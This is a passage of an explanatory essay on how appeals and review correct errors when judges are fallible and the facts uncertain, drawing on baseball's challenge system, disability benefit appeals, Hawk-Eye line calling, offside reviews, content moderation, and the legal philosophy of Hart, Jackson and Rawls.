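# Appeals and error correction where judges are fallible and the facts uncertain

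## The parts of a system that rests on human judges

Many institutions decide cases without knowing the facts for certain. A court decides whether a defendant committed a crime that the judge and jury did not see. A benefit office decides whether an applicant is too ill to work, a content moderator decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and a person grading an AI system decides whether its answer is right. Most of these institutions let someone else review some of the decisions and change them. The second judge is fallible too, so a review can correct an error, miss it, or replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

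Systems that rest on human judges share the same eight parts, though they differ in almost everything else. A rule states what follows from which facts. Someone must apply the rule to an event or a lasting condition, and an observer perceives that event or condition, or some trace of it. The record is whatever survives for others to examine. The first decision is the ruling of the person or system that judges the case first. The remaining parts are a way to ask for review, a reviewer, and a point of finality, after which the decision stands whether it is right or wrong.

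A review is any second judgement of a decision. An appeal is a review that someone affected by the decision has asked for. Ground truth is what is the case, whatever any judge says. A reference standard is the best available procedure for settling a question, and in practice people treat its results as true.

### A called pitch

Baseball shows all eight parts within a few seconds. A pitcher throws the ball past a batter to a catcher, and if the batter does not swing, an umpire behind the catcher calls the pitch a strike (good for the pitcher) or a ball (good for the batter). Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. Until 2026, when Major League Baseball (MLB) introduced its Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge System, major league players could only argue about a bad call.

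*Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), a guide on the league's website, works through a case that involves nearly every part of the system. A runner is on second base with nobody out, and the batter has three balls and two strikes, so the next call will either walk him or put him out. The batter lets the pitch go by, and the umpire calls a ball. Meanwhile, the runner sprints for third base and beats the catcher's throw.

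The rule is that a pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the strike zone, a rectangle over the middle of home plate that the league scales to each batter's height. The event is the ball passing through or outside that rectangle. The umpire is both the observer and the first judge, and he sees the pitch only once, briefly. Another of the league's guides, *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System* (2026), cites a figure from UmpScorecards, a website that grades umpires, that they call roughly 94% of pitches correctly. No one else can inspect what the umpire saw. The record comes from twelve cameras around the edge of the field that track the location of each pitch, according to MLB's announcement of the system (2025).

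The catcher thinks the pitch was a strike and taps his helmet to ask for a review. Only the catcher, the pitcher and the batter may do this, and the player has about two seconds to decide, without help from teammates or the dugout. An umpire who thinks the player had help or took too long refuses the challenge.

Each team starts the game with two challenges. It loses one when the cameras confirm the umpire's call and keeps it when they contradict him. A team that is always right can therefore go on challenging all day, while a team that has been wrong twice has no appeal left, however bad the next call. (If the game runs into extra innings, a team with no challenges left gets one for each inning.)

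The system reviews the call without a human judge. It compares the tracked position of the ball with the batter's zone and shows the result on the scoreboard. In the league's spring 2025 trial, a challenge took 13.8 seconds on average.

Here the scoreboard shows a strike, so the batter is out. The runner still stays on third, because the wrong call didn't affect the catcher's attempt to throw him out. If the catcher had heard "ball four" and stopped playing, the umpire could have sent the runner back, according to ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season*. So even with cameras, undoing an error takes some human judgement, in this case about what the players would have done if the first call had been right.

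The rules provide no appeal from the cameras. If nobody challenges a call within two seconds, it becomes final. The vast majority of calls become final this way, since players in the spring trial challenged 2.6% of called pitches. Over the whole 2026 season, the cameras overturned 54% of challenged calls, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026), but players had picked out those calls as doubtful. The system also needs a default for when the reviewer has no evidence. If the cameras fail to track a challenged pitch, the umpire's call stands and the team keeps its challenge. In the spring trial, the cameras failed to track four of 88,534 pitches.

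### A claim with no camera

A claim for US Social Security disability benefits has the same eight parts, but almost all of them are harder to fill.

Under the rule, the decision depends on whether the claimant can still work despite an impairment. The agency has to judge a condition that lasts months or years and often involves pain. Only the claimant can observe that pain directly, and the claimant also has money at stake. The Social Security Administration's regulation, *§ 404.1529. How we evaluate symptoms, including pain*, describes pain as "subjective and difficult to quantify" and prescribes two steps in place of a measurement.

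To pass the first step, a claimant needs medical signs or laboratory findings showing an impairment that could reasonably be expected to produce the pain. The claimant's own statements cannot establish a disability without them. At the second step, the agency judges how intense and persistent the pain is and how far it limits work. It considers nearly anything, including daily activities, medication and its side effects, whether the person lies flat or sleeps on a board for relief, what doctors report, and what the agency's own employees noticed. Examiners look for conflicts between the claimant's statements and the other evidence, but they may not reject those statements solely because the objective medical evidence does not support them. Two conscientious examiners could follow both steps correctly and still disagree.

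The record is a file of statements, test results and opinions, and the person who decides usually did not observe any of what it describes. The file can also grow, because eCFR's *§ 404.900 Introduction*, a US federal regulation, commits the agency to consider any information the claimant presents at each step, with some limits at the later stages. This makes a reversal harder to interpret than in baseball, where the cameras track the same pitch that the umpire judged. A later reviewer of a benefit claim may have an X-ray that the first examiner never had, and may reverse a decision that was reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

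A claimant can appeal a Social Security Administration decision at four levels, in order: reconsideration by the agency, a hearing before an administrative law judge (an official who hears such cases within the agency), review by the agency's Appeals Council, and review by a federal court. The claimant generally has 60 days after receiving each decision to appeal it. Under the agency's manual, Social Security Administration (2023), the Appeals Council can also review a judge's decision on its own initiative. Such a review is not an appeal, because nobody affected by the decision has asked for it.

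Claimants face nothing like the two-challenge limit, but the time appeals take also limits them to some extent. The Social Security Administration's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals* gives average processing times of 226 days for a first disability claim, 241 for a reconsideration and 284 for a hearing. Someone who went through all three stages at the average pace would wait 751 days for decisions, not counting the time between stages.

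A decision becomes final gradually. A claimant who misses a deadline loses the right to further review, both in the agency and in court, unless there was good cause for the delay. But the Social Security Administration's *§ 404.988. Conditions for reopening* still allows the agency to reopen the decision for any reason within 12 months of the notice of the initial determination, within four years for good cause, and at any time if someone obtained the decision by fraud.

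The most important difference for error correction is whether the reviewer can observe the disputed fact better than the first judge could. In baseball the reviewer has a better instrument, good enough for everyone to use it as the reference standard. An administrative law judge may have a fuller file and may hear the claimant in person, but has no more access to the claimant's pain than the first examiner had. When the two disagree, the later decision prevails because the rules rank it higher, but that ranking does not make it more likely to be correct.

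### Ways of being wrong

A judge can act when he should not, or fail to act when he should. Statisticians call the first error a false positive and the second a false negative. A benefit office makes the first when it pays someone who can work and the second when it refuses someone who cannot. If calling a strike counts as acting, an umpire makes the first when he calls a strike on a pitch outside the zone and the second when he calls a ball on a pitch inside it.

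The two errors are worth distinguishing because they hurt different people, and because the easy ways of reducing one tend to increase the other. An office that starts to demand more medical proof will pay fewer people who could work and turn away more who cannot. The same two errors can occur at review, where acting means reversing a decision. A reviewer can reverse a correct decision, which is a wrongful reversal, or leave a wrong one in place.

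Bias and noise show up only over many decisions. Bias is error that leans one way on average. Before 2026, for example, umpires generally called a strike zone more lenient to pitchers than the one the cameras now apply. Noise is unwanted scatter between judgements of the same case. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* describes plenty of it in the same period, with the boundary of the zone varying from umpire to umpire, between games with the same umpire, and even between pitches in a single game.

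A system can have bias without noise or noise without bias. If every examiner in a benefit office discounts reports of pain by the same excessive amount, the office has bias but no noise, and a claimant gets the same wrong answer from all of them. In a second office, half the examiners are too sceptical and half are too trusting by the same amount. That office may show no bias on average, but a claimant's income depends on which examiner gets the file. Asking for another examiner could change the answer in the second office but never in the first.

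How much a second judge can add depends on whether the two judges' errors are independent or shared. They are independent if the first judge's being wrong makes the second no more likely to be wrong:

P(second wrong | first wrong) = P(second wrong)

Suppose two judges each err in one case out of ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case out of a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). If they err in exactly the same cases, both will be wrong in one case out of ten, and the second judge will catch none of the first judge's errors.

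A catcher who blocks the umpire's view does not block the cameras around the field, so the umpire and the video reviewers do not share that cause of error. But a medical report that misstates how far a claimant can walk will mislead every examiner who relies on it. The Social Security Administration assigns a reconsideration to someone who took no part in the first determination, which removes at least one shared cause of error, a person's reluctance to admit his own mistake. However, the new examiner starts with all the evidence used the first time, plus any received since. Unless the new evidence exposes the faulty report, the new examiner will repeat the error.

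### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

All this assumes that a decision can be wrong even when everyone followed the procedure, which is not true of every procedure. The standard account of when it is true comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, in section 14 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls sorted procedures by whether there is a standard for the right outcome independent of the procedure and, if so, whether the procedure is certain to meet it.

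Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake among several people. The fair outcome, equal slices, is known in advance. One person cuts the cake and takes the last slice. Since the others will leave him the smallest, he does best by cutting equally. This assumes that he wants as much cake as he can get and can cut accurately. A lecture slide on the passage, *Rawls on procedures*, has a variant in which a good scale weighs the pieces and the crumbs, so that equality depends on measurement instead of the cutter's self-interest.

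A criminal trial has an independent standard for its verdict: the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But nobody knows how to design a trial that always meets this standard. The judge and jury may do everything properly and still convict an innocent person or free a guilty one.

Fair gambling is an example of pure procedural justice. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of the money is fair. There is no separate standard for which distribution is right. The bets must actually take place, because only the betting makes the result fair.

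Courts, benefit offices and umpires mostly work under imperfect procedures, meaning that a correct answer exists but they have no sure way to find it. Whether a pitch touched the strike zone, or whether a claimant can hold down a job, does not depend on what anyone decides. The event is over by the time anyone judges it, or it is something like pain, which outsiders could never observe. The people who know most about it often have a stake in the answer, and the record includes only part of what happened.

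Baseball comes closest to having the scale, but its procedure is still imperfect because the cameras settle only pitches that a player challenges in time, and a team can run out of challenges. MLB accepted these limits partly by choice. It also tested a version in the minor leagues in which the cameras called every pitch, but set it aside because players, managers and fans preferred to keep the umpire.

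"Mostly" is needed because some decisions do not fit. A court that assigns cases to its judges by lot uses a pure procedure for that step. A rule, such as a ban on "offensive" posts, may also be so vague that some cases have no correct answer.

What someone can complain about after a procedure depends on the kind of procedure it was. A gambler who lost has a grievance only if the dice were loaded or someone broke the rules. An innocent person convicted after a trial in which no one did anything wrong still has a grievance, but an appeal system that allows only complaints about conduct gives him no remedy.

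## Why every observation is partly a judgement

The cameras in a baseball park come close to observing a pitch without human judgement. They do not get all the way there, because people had to decide what the strike zone was before any camera could show whether a ball touched it. The same is true well beyond baseball, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. Every observation reaches the facts through senses or instruments, and these sometimes err.
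2. To report what they observe, people have to place it in a category, such as "strike", "offside" or "unable to work".
3. Someone has to choose where the category ends, and the facts do not settle that choice.

If all three are true, every report of an observation contains some judgement. The argument leaves open how much.

When an instrument's reading may be wrong, someone has to decide how far to trust it, and what to do if the possible error is larger than the margin in dispute. Those decisions are judgements, although the instrument's error is not.

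*Why You Don't Have to Choose between Accuracy and Human Officiating* (Bordner, 2019) uses the case of Pluto to show that people decide where categories end, even though the world can seem already sorted. Astronomers had long known Pluto's size, shape, mass and orbit when Mike Brown discovered Eris, another distant body, in 2005. Early measurements suggested that Eris was larger, so it was hard to see how Pluto could be a planet if Eris was not. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union added to its definition the condition that a planet must have enough mass to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto did not meet this condition and stopped being a planet. A better telescope could not have settled the dispute, because the answer depended on what astronomers wanted to use the word "planet" for.

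### The edges of the strike zone

According to MLB's *ABS Dashboard* (2026), the automated strike zone is 17 inches wide, the same as home plate. Its top is at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%, with the batter measured without cleats. For a six-foot batter, the zone runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. Raising the top to 54.5% would add about 0.7 inches and turn some balls into strikes, and no camera could show which percentage is correct.

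The traditional rule, as Bordner quotes it, puts the top of the strike zone halfway between the batter's shoulders and the top of his uniform pants, and the bottom at the hollow below the kneecap. Both depend on his stance as he prepares to swing, so crouching shrinks his zone, which it wouldn't do if the zone were based on his standing height.

The league also had to choose where along the ball's flight to judge its position. The system uses the middle of the plate rather than the front. The plate is 17 inches deep, so a curveball descending at ten degrees drops about an inch and a half between the front and the middle (8.5 inches × tan 10°). It can clip the bottom of the zone at the front edge and be below it by the middle. Two people who agree on the pitch's whole path could still disagree about whether it was a strike if they don't know which point the league uses.

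### Seeing and believing

Two philosophers of science argued that people often categorise what they observe as they see it, rather than in a separate step afterwards.

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the same dawn. The same light reaches both men's eyes, but Tycho, who believes the earth stands still, sees the sun climb above the horizon, while Kepler, who believes the earth turns, sees the horizon roll away from a stationary sun. Philosophers call such observation theory-laden, meaning that what people already believe helps determine what they take themselves to see.

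Thomas Kuhn made a similar case in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), drawing partly on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards for a fraction of a second. Most of the cards were ordinary, but a few had the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. At the shortest exposures people usually named an ordinary card, perhaps the four of spades, and noticed nothing odd. With longer exposures they began to hesitate, and most eventually worked out what was wrong.

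Belief influences only some of what a person sees. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point different ways, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Prior knowledge can also help a person see accurately. A radiologist's knowledge lets her find a fracture in an X-ray that looks like grey fog to a patient.

Instruments depend on prior assumptions too. Ball-tracking software needs a rule for which pixels belong to the ball and which to its shadow, and a model of how the ball moves when no camera is recording it.

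### A ball on a tennis line

Human judgement is easy to remove from line calls in tennis because they depend only on whether the ball touched the line, and no one has to consider what the player intended. *You still cannot be serious!* (Armstrong, 2025) reports that Wimbledon replaced all 300 of its line judges in 2025 with 18 cameras and the Hawk-Eye tracking system. MLB's cameras rely on the same technology.

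Hawk-Eye's *Electronic Line Calling Technology* (2016) describes how the system gets from camera images to a call. Software finds the centre of the ball in each image, then combines the images from several cameras, whose positions are known, to work out where the ball was in three dimensions. It repeats this for every frame and joins the results into one path. It uses the path to calculate the area of court that the ball touched, and then draws a picture. The mark that spectators see is therefore the result of a calculation rather than a photograph of the bounce.

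Error can enter at each of these steps. Software has to fill in the ball's position between frames (Collins and Evans, 2008, *You cannot be serious!*). Limited to public sources, Collins and Evans found only one frame rate for Hawk-Eye, 120 a second, in a 2004 cricket article. At that rate, a 150 mph serve would travel almost two feet between frames. Wind can shake the cameras, and sun and shadow can make the ball harder to pick out. The ball also flattens and slides or rolls along the ground during the bounce, which lasts less than a hundredth of a second, according to *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (ELC Authorisation Body, 2026), the standard that tracking systems must meet for use in professional tennis.

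The maker has published more than one figure for the average size of the resulting error. Collins and Evans found 3.6 mm on its website in 2008, while its own 2016 document gives 2.6 mm, from tests that the International Tennis Federation ran in 2006. The most recent figure is second-hand, from the tennis blog Tennisnerd (2025), which reports that the company now promises 2.2 mm. The official standard of January 2026 is looser than any of these. At the top level, a system may be off by up to 5 mm on average along any one line and by up to 10 mm on any single bounce, and it must get every in-or-out call right except within 5 mm of the edge. Testers take the "true" position from high-speed video, which they read to the nearest millimetre. The video is therefore a reference standard in the sense already defined, and it is another instrument.

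An average does not show how often larger errors happen. Collins and Evans estimated this roughly by assuming that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. An average error of 3.6 mm then implies a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 4.5 mm, and one reading in twenty would be off by more than 9 mm.

They applied this to a call in the 2007 Wimbledon final. A line judge had called Rafael Nadal's shot out, Nadal challenged, and Hawk-Eye put the ball in by 1 mm. Roger Federer was furious. One can take their assumptions a step further and ask how likely it was that the ball was really out:

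P(out) = Φ(−d/σ)

Here d is how far inside the line the system places the ball, σ is the standard deviation of its error, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With d = 1 mm and σ = 4.5 mm, the chance that the ball was out is about 41%. With the newer average of 2.2 mm, it is still about 36%. If the system had placed the ball 10 mm inside the line, the chance would have been about 1%, even with the older figure.

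This calculation ignores any other evidence about where the ball landed, and it may overstate the chance that the call was wrong. In IEEE Spectrum's *Hawkeye in the Crosshairs at Wimbledon Again*, Paul Hawkins, who invented the system, says that the error is much lower than average for balls landing at the back of the line, as this one did. But even a standard deviation of 1 mm would leave a 16% chance that the call was wrong. The company accepted that it could not prove the ball was in, only that this was likely.

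Collins and Evans think that Hawk-Eye probably does better than a human umpire in most circumstances, but they object to the picture it produces. Viewers see a crisp mark overlapping a crisp line and aren't told that the overlap is smaller than the system's average error. Collins and Evans would draw a circle of possible positions around the mark, state the level of confidence in the call, and label the image as a simulation. They also think broadcasters of the 2008 Australian Open made things worse by not showing the ordinary replay when Hawk-Eye decided a call, which left viewers with nothing to compare to the simulation.

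They also doubt that it means anything to call a ball "in by one millimetre". A tennis ball is furry and a line painted on grass has a ragged edge, so someone would first have to decide which fibres count as the ball and which blades of grass count as the line. The software avoids this problem because its virtual ball and line have perfect edges.

This is not a reason for players to trust their eyes instead. In Dubai in 2007, Hawk-Eye called a ball in although Nadal, his opponent Mikhail Youzhny and the umpire all thought it was out. Nadal pointed to the mark on the court, which was clear of the line. But the ELC Authorisation Body explains that on a hard court like Dubai's, the ball may not press hard enough to leave a mark until some time after it first touches the ground, so the mark can be smaller than the area of contact. The three men were also inferring where the ball had landed, from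 a mark whose accuracy nobody had checked.

Accuracy figures in millimetres also leave out cruder failures. During a match at Wimbledon in 2025, someone switched off the tracking by mistake for three points, and a shot that landed clearly past the baseline went uncalled, according to AP's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025).

### An offside frame

Football's offside rule adds a second event, so officials have to decide when the ball was played as well as where the players were. Roughly, an attacker is offside if he is nearer the opponents' goal than both the ball and the second-last opponent when a teammate plays the ball. He commits an offence only if he then becomes involved in play. The video assistant referee picks the frame that shows the pass, draws a line across the pitch level with the relevant defender, and checks whether any part of the attacker other than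 his hands and arms is beyond it.

Collins (2020), in *This is not a penalty!*, argued that officials judging offside can place the lines accurately within a frame but cannot choose the frame with the same accuracy. The cameras ran at 50 frames a second, and the boot can meet the ball at any point between two frames. If an attacker sprints forward at 8 metres a second while a defender steps up the other way at 4, the gap between them changes by 24 cm from one frame to the next. Collins estimated the possible error at about 25 cm, which is near the worst case, and cited other calculations of about 18 cm and 13 cm. All of these are far larger than the margins officials were acting on, such as the 2.4 cm by which they ruled Raheem Sterling offside in August 2019.

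Better equipment has since reduced this source of error. At the 2022 World Cup, FIFA used a ball containing a sensor that sent data 500 times a second. With the same two players, the gap would change by only 2.4 cm between readings.

But some of the difficulty came from defining body parts rather than from timing. In November 2019, officials disallowed a goal by Liverpool's Roberto Firmino because they judged his right shoulder to be ahead of a defender's knee. A shoulder counts for offside and an arm does not, but the body has no clear line between them. Football's lawmakers later put the boundary level with the bottom of the armpit. They could have chosen a different boundary, which would have changed the decisions on some goals.

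Officials must also decide whether an offside player who never touches the ball has interfered with play, for instance by blocking a defender's view. A camera can show where he stood, but the official still has to judge whether his position affected what the defender did. Collins would leave more of the rule to such judgement and give the attacking side the benefit of any doubt.

### A post that may be hate speech

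Suppose a platform bans attacks on people for their ethnicity or religion, and a user writes "These animals need to go home" under a photograph of a street brawl.

The moderator has the post exactly as the user wrote it, with no gap between frames and nothing left to measure, so almost all of the difficulty is in deciding whether the post fits the category. "These animals" may mean the men in the photograph or the ethnic group that most of them belong to. "Home" may mean the other end of the street or another country. The user may even be repeating someone else's words to complain about them.

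Some of these questions have true answers, since the user presumably meant something. But the moderator can infer that meaning only from context, such as the user's earlier posts, the replies, and local slang. Hanson's point therefore matters more here than on a tennis court. A moderator who knows "go home" as the slogan of a local campaign against immigrants may read it as a threat, while a colleague reads it as irritation at some drunks.

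Other questions have no answer until someone refines the rule. Perhaps the user meant only the brawlers but would not have called them animals if they had belonged to his own group. The rule doesn't settle whether that is an attack on them for their ethnicity, and learning more about the user would not help. Bordner notices the same problem in sport, where officials have to decide whether a foul was flagrant or a player's conduct unsporting. He argues that when the criteria are unclear, nobody can say whether the call was accurate.

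### Objections

One objection is that measurement is not judgement. A thermometer has no opinion about the temperature, and Hawk-Eye has none about tennis.

An instrument gives a position with some error, but the umpire has to decide "in" or "out". Collins and Evans found a clear example of this in a passage about cricket in Hawk-Eye's patent application. A batsman can be out if his leg stops a ball that would otherwise have hit the wicket, so the system has to project the path the ball would have taken. It reports a hit if the probability of one is above a given threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and a different one would give different verdicts from the same data.

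The objection is right, though, that once people have fixed the threshold and the edges, the system applies them in the same way to every player, and nobody has to exercise judgement on each call. The judgement has moved to an earlier stage, which an ordinary appeal cannot reach. A batter can challenge a call that put the ball in the wrong place, but he cannot use a challenge to argue that the top of the zone is too high.

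People can also disagree about what the machine should be accurate at. Some balls brush the line, skid, and bounce up well beyond it, and human judges would generally call them "out". Collins and Evans discuss this case and propose that machines should copy consistent human tendencies like this one and remove only the random errors, so that the game stays the same at every level. On that view, the 2007 ball should have been out even if it did touch the line by a millimetre. One could describe this as keeping an old error or as changing the definition of "in", and knowing the ball's exact path would not settle which description is right.

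Someone could accept all this and still object that the remaining judgement is too small to matter. Bordner's case for machine accuracy supports this objection. He puts baseball umpires at 90% accuracy on balls and strikes at best, below the UmpScorecards figure of 94%, and the tracking system the league then used at 99%. Umpires missed more than 34,000 calls in 2018. He argues that once a sport has decided a fact matters, it should not track that fact with an unreliable method when a better one is available.

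Bordner insists that the criteria are chosen, and he thinks some vagueness probably cannot be removed from any of them. A sport that wants human officials could choose criteria that people can judge well, for example by asking only whether a ball crossed a clearly marked threshold. Bordner regards the changes this would require as a reason to give officials technology instead.

Most observations require very little judgement. A tennis serve that lands a metre out, for example, is plainly out. But people rarely dispute calls like that one. They dispute close calls, where the instrument's error and the exact placing of the boundary can both change the answer. Judgement may therefore matter a lot in the calls that reach a reviewer, even if it matters very little across all calls. Coarser criteria would reduce the number of close calls but not eliminate them, since a ball can land very close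 to any threshold, however clearly marked.

Evidence about how well instruments perform is also scarcest for close calls. The International Tennis Federation told Collins and Evans in 2008 that a full evaluation normally involved 100 to 120 bounces, of which around 10% landed within 5 mm of the line. A full evaluation therefore included about a dozen shots of the kind most likely to cause an argument.

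The last objection is that the argument makes truth a matter of opinion. If people choose the categories, they may seem able to choose the facts.

Observations are only partly judgements, because choosing where a category ends does not determine what falls inside it. The league set the top of the strike zone at 53.5% of the batter's height, but that choice doesn't affect where a pitch goes, and one that passes a six-foot batter at eye level is outside the zone under every proposed definition. There must also be a fact to get wrong for an error to exist. A ball-tracking system's error of 3.6 mm is the distance between the mark it drew and the place where the ball landed. In the playing-card experiment, people could correct themselves by looking longer because the card was a black four of hearts whatever they called it.

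The objection does have a point where a category is vague. If a rule really leaves it open whether a post is an attack, then no answer was correct before someone decided, and calling the decision an error makes little sense. But a vague border leaves the clear cases clear. (Whether an official's final word can itself make a ball in or out is a separate question.)

### What makes the share large or small

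How much judgement an observation requires depends partly on how far the case is from the boundary, relative to the instrument's error. If a system has an average error of 3 mm, there is almost nothing to decide about a ball 10 cm out, but a great deal to decide about a ball 1 mm out. Better instruments narrow the range of doubtful cases, as the sensor in the football did.

How much judgement an observation takes also depends on how much of the category the rule spells out. A platform could ban a list of particular slurs, and moderators would agree about nearly every post. But the people who write the list would exercise the judgement instead, and they would make mistakes a moderator could have avoided. A user who quotes the abuse she has received would break the rule, while someone who expresses the same hatred in polite words would not. Spelling things out works better in tennis because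 the line has no purpose beyond marking where the court ends.

Some decisions depend on facts that can't be observed directly, such as pain or intention. Two disability examiners can follow the same regulation and still disagree about a claimant's pain, because each has to decide how much weight to give the indirect evidence.

The way to reduce judgement therefore depends on the system. A tennis tournament can buy faster cameras. A laboratory that marks an AI system's answers against a key may need to check the key, since a person wrote that too. A platform whose moderators disagree about a post already has an exact copy of the post, so a second review will help only if the second moderator knows more about the speaker or has a clearer rule.

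## Whether a final decision can be wrong

When no further appeal is possible, people often say that the last judge's word is the result. They may mean that the last judge is always right, or only that the ruling settles what happens next, such as whether the batter leaves the field or the prisoner stays in prison. Or they may mean that the ruling creates the fact, as an auctioneer completes the sale of a painting by bringing down the hammer.

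A judge can't be mistaken about a fact that the ruling itself creates, because there was no earlier fact to get wrong. But a ruling can settle what happens next without creating the facts it is based on. If a referee ends a football match a minute early and nobody can appeal, the match is over even though it was a minute short.

### Hart's scorer

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered this question in chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He used the example of a game to respond to theorists who held that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

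At first the players in a game keep score themselves, applying a scoring rule as honestly as they can and sometimes disagreeing. Then they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. The players can still say what they think the score is, but their statements no longer affect the result, so in that sense the score is now what the scorer says it is.

However, the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as well as he can. If he misses a goal that everyone else saw, the goal does not count, but he has still made a mistake. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a paper on judicial decisions, takes Hart's main point to be that the scoring rule gives people reasons to criticise a ruling they cannot change.

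Hart compared this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to record. That scorer is infallible, so players could try to predict his rulings but could not argue that one was wrong. He would also have nothing to consult before ruling, whereas a scorer in an ordinary game watches the play because his rulings are supposed to depend on it.

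An ordinary game can survive some bad rulings. Hart thought that if they became frequent, or if the scorer stopped trying to follow the rule, the players would at some point either reject the rulings or be playing a different game, "scorer's discretion", under the old name. He did not say exactly where that point lies, and probably could not have.

According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Hart accepted that judges have some discretion, and even make law where the rules give no answer, but denied that this turns the whole of law into scorer's discretion. In *What Do Umpires Do Exactly?*, Piacente (2017) gives an example from baseball, taken from the philosopher J. S. Russell. In 1887 a Louisville player crossed home plate, then turned round and got in the way of the Brooklyn catcher, who therefore could not tag the next runner. The rules forbade interference by baserunners, but a player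 who has scored is no longer a baserunner. The umpire, Wes Curry, called the next runner out anyway. If the rules gave no answer, Curry's call made the runner out rather than reporting that he already was. Someone could still say that Curry had decided badly, but not that he had misread a rule.

### Jackson's remark

In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote the best-known sentence on this subject: "we are infallible only because we are final." The surrounding passage shows he meant that the Court can be wrong, although readers sometimes take the sentence to mean that it cannot.

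The case concerned four black prisoners under sentence of death in North Carolina, who argued that racism had tainted the selection of their juries, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen*. They had lost in the state courts and asked federal courts to look again. Jackson agreed with the majority, which ruled against them, but wrote separately because he objected to giving a convict what amounted to a new trial before a federal judge. He argued that a court reviewing another court's decisions always reverses some of them because judges have different outlooks, so a reversal doesn't prove that the higher court has done better justice. He said a "super-Supreme Court" would reverse a substantial proportion of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

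A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose that every case has one right answer out of two, and that two courts each get one case in ten wrong, independently of each other. They will disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

P(reversal) = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

When the second court reverses a decision, it is as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. A third court that is also right 90% of the time would reverse half of those reversals (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5), but only about 11% of the decisions on which the first two courts agreed. These figures only illustrate the point, because real courts differ in skill and share some of their errors. But they show that half of a higher court's reversals could be overturned even if it is no worse than the courts above and below it.

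So Jackson's "infallible" is ironic. He claimed that the Court has the last word because of its place in the hierarchy, and that no one above it can declare it mistaken. He did not claim that its answers are true, or that its decisions make them true. He also said that reversals don't prove higher courts are better than lower ones, but he did not claim that they are no better.

The same decision shows that a conviction can become final for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Some of the prisoners had completed their state appeal one day after the 60-day limit, and North Carolina's highest court had refused to consider it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that failing to use an available state remedy also barred federal review, unless something had prevented the prisoners from using it. Their convictions stood because they missed the deadline, which had no bearing on how the jury had been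 chosen.

### The umpire and the gods

An old baseball story has three umpires explaining their work. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says that until he calls them, they "ain't" anything. (Lawyers tell it about themselves too: the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Judge not, that ye be not judged* uses it to introduce a discussion of how judges think.)

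*Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong* (Griffioen, 2015) treats the story as a version of a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Griffioen asks whether an umpire calls a runner out because he is out, or whether the runner is out because the umpire calls him out.

Her test case is a call from 2 June 2010. The Detroit pitcher Armando Galarraga had retired 26 batters in a row and needed one more for a perfect game, in which no opponent reaches base. Only 20 pitchers in major league history had managed one. The last batter, Jason Donald, hit a ground ball, and the throw appeared to reach first base before he did. The umpire, Jim Joyce, called him safe. After video showed that the throw had arrived first, Joyce apologised in tears. The call stood, so Galarraga does not have a perfect game.

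Nearly everyone, including Joyce, said that the call was wrong. Griffioen disagrees, though she does not deny what the video shows. She argues that an umpire can be mistaken about whether a runner reached the base before the ball, but not about whether he is safe, because being safe means being entitled to the base and the umpire's call creates that entitlement. On her view, Joyce's call that Donald was safe could not be false because it was more like an order than a report.

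Russell objects to views of this kind because, if a call cannot be false, nobody can criticise an umpire for getting it wrong. In his account, the call reports what happened and also fixes the official result, so it can be false and still stand. Griffioen replies that people can criticise a call without saying it is false, because the umpire may have been careless or biased, or may have misjudged the facts on which he based it. In her view, Joyce misjudged the facts.

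Once Griffioen grants this, much of the dispute is about the word "safe". Both philosophers accept that there was a fact about whether the ball beat the runner, that Joyce got it wrong, and that Donald was entitled to stay on the base. Russell's usage fits better with how people argue about calls, since a manager who shouts "He was out!" knows that the umpire has just ruled him safe. It also fits better with video review, where an official overturns a call because the ball got there first. Griffioen acknowledges that the league's 2014 replay rules favor this usage, and regrets it. The rulebook gives some support to each side, because it defines a strike as a legal pitch "when so called by the umpire" and then lists conditions that the pitch has to meet.

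The choice of view matters more when a league considers replacing umpires. If facts about the game do not depend on the umpire, he is a measuring instrument, and a league can swap him for a better one. NHPR's *Nobody's Perfect* describes the rival view, in which the umpire is a special kind of player, and replacing him to improve the game makes as little sense as replacing the pitcher. Major League Baseball's challenge system fits neither view well, since the umpire's call counts unless a player challenges it and the camera system gives a different result.

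### What television took from the referee

The sociologist Harry Collins named two things that referees used to have together. Epistemological privilege means that the official is in the best position to know what happened. Stauff (2023), in *Transparency and Controversy in Sports*, traces it to referees' closeness to the play and their training, which teaches them where to stand and how to classify messy events. Ontological authority is the power to sort a continuous stream of play into "goal" or "no goal", "penalty" or "no penalty".

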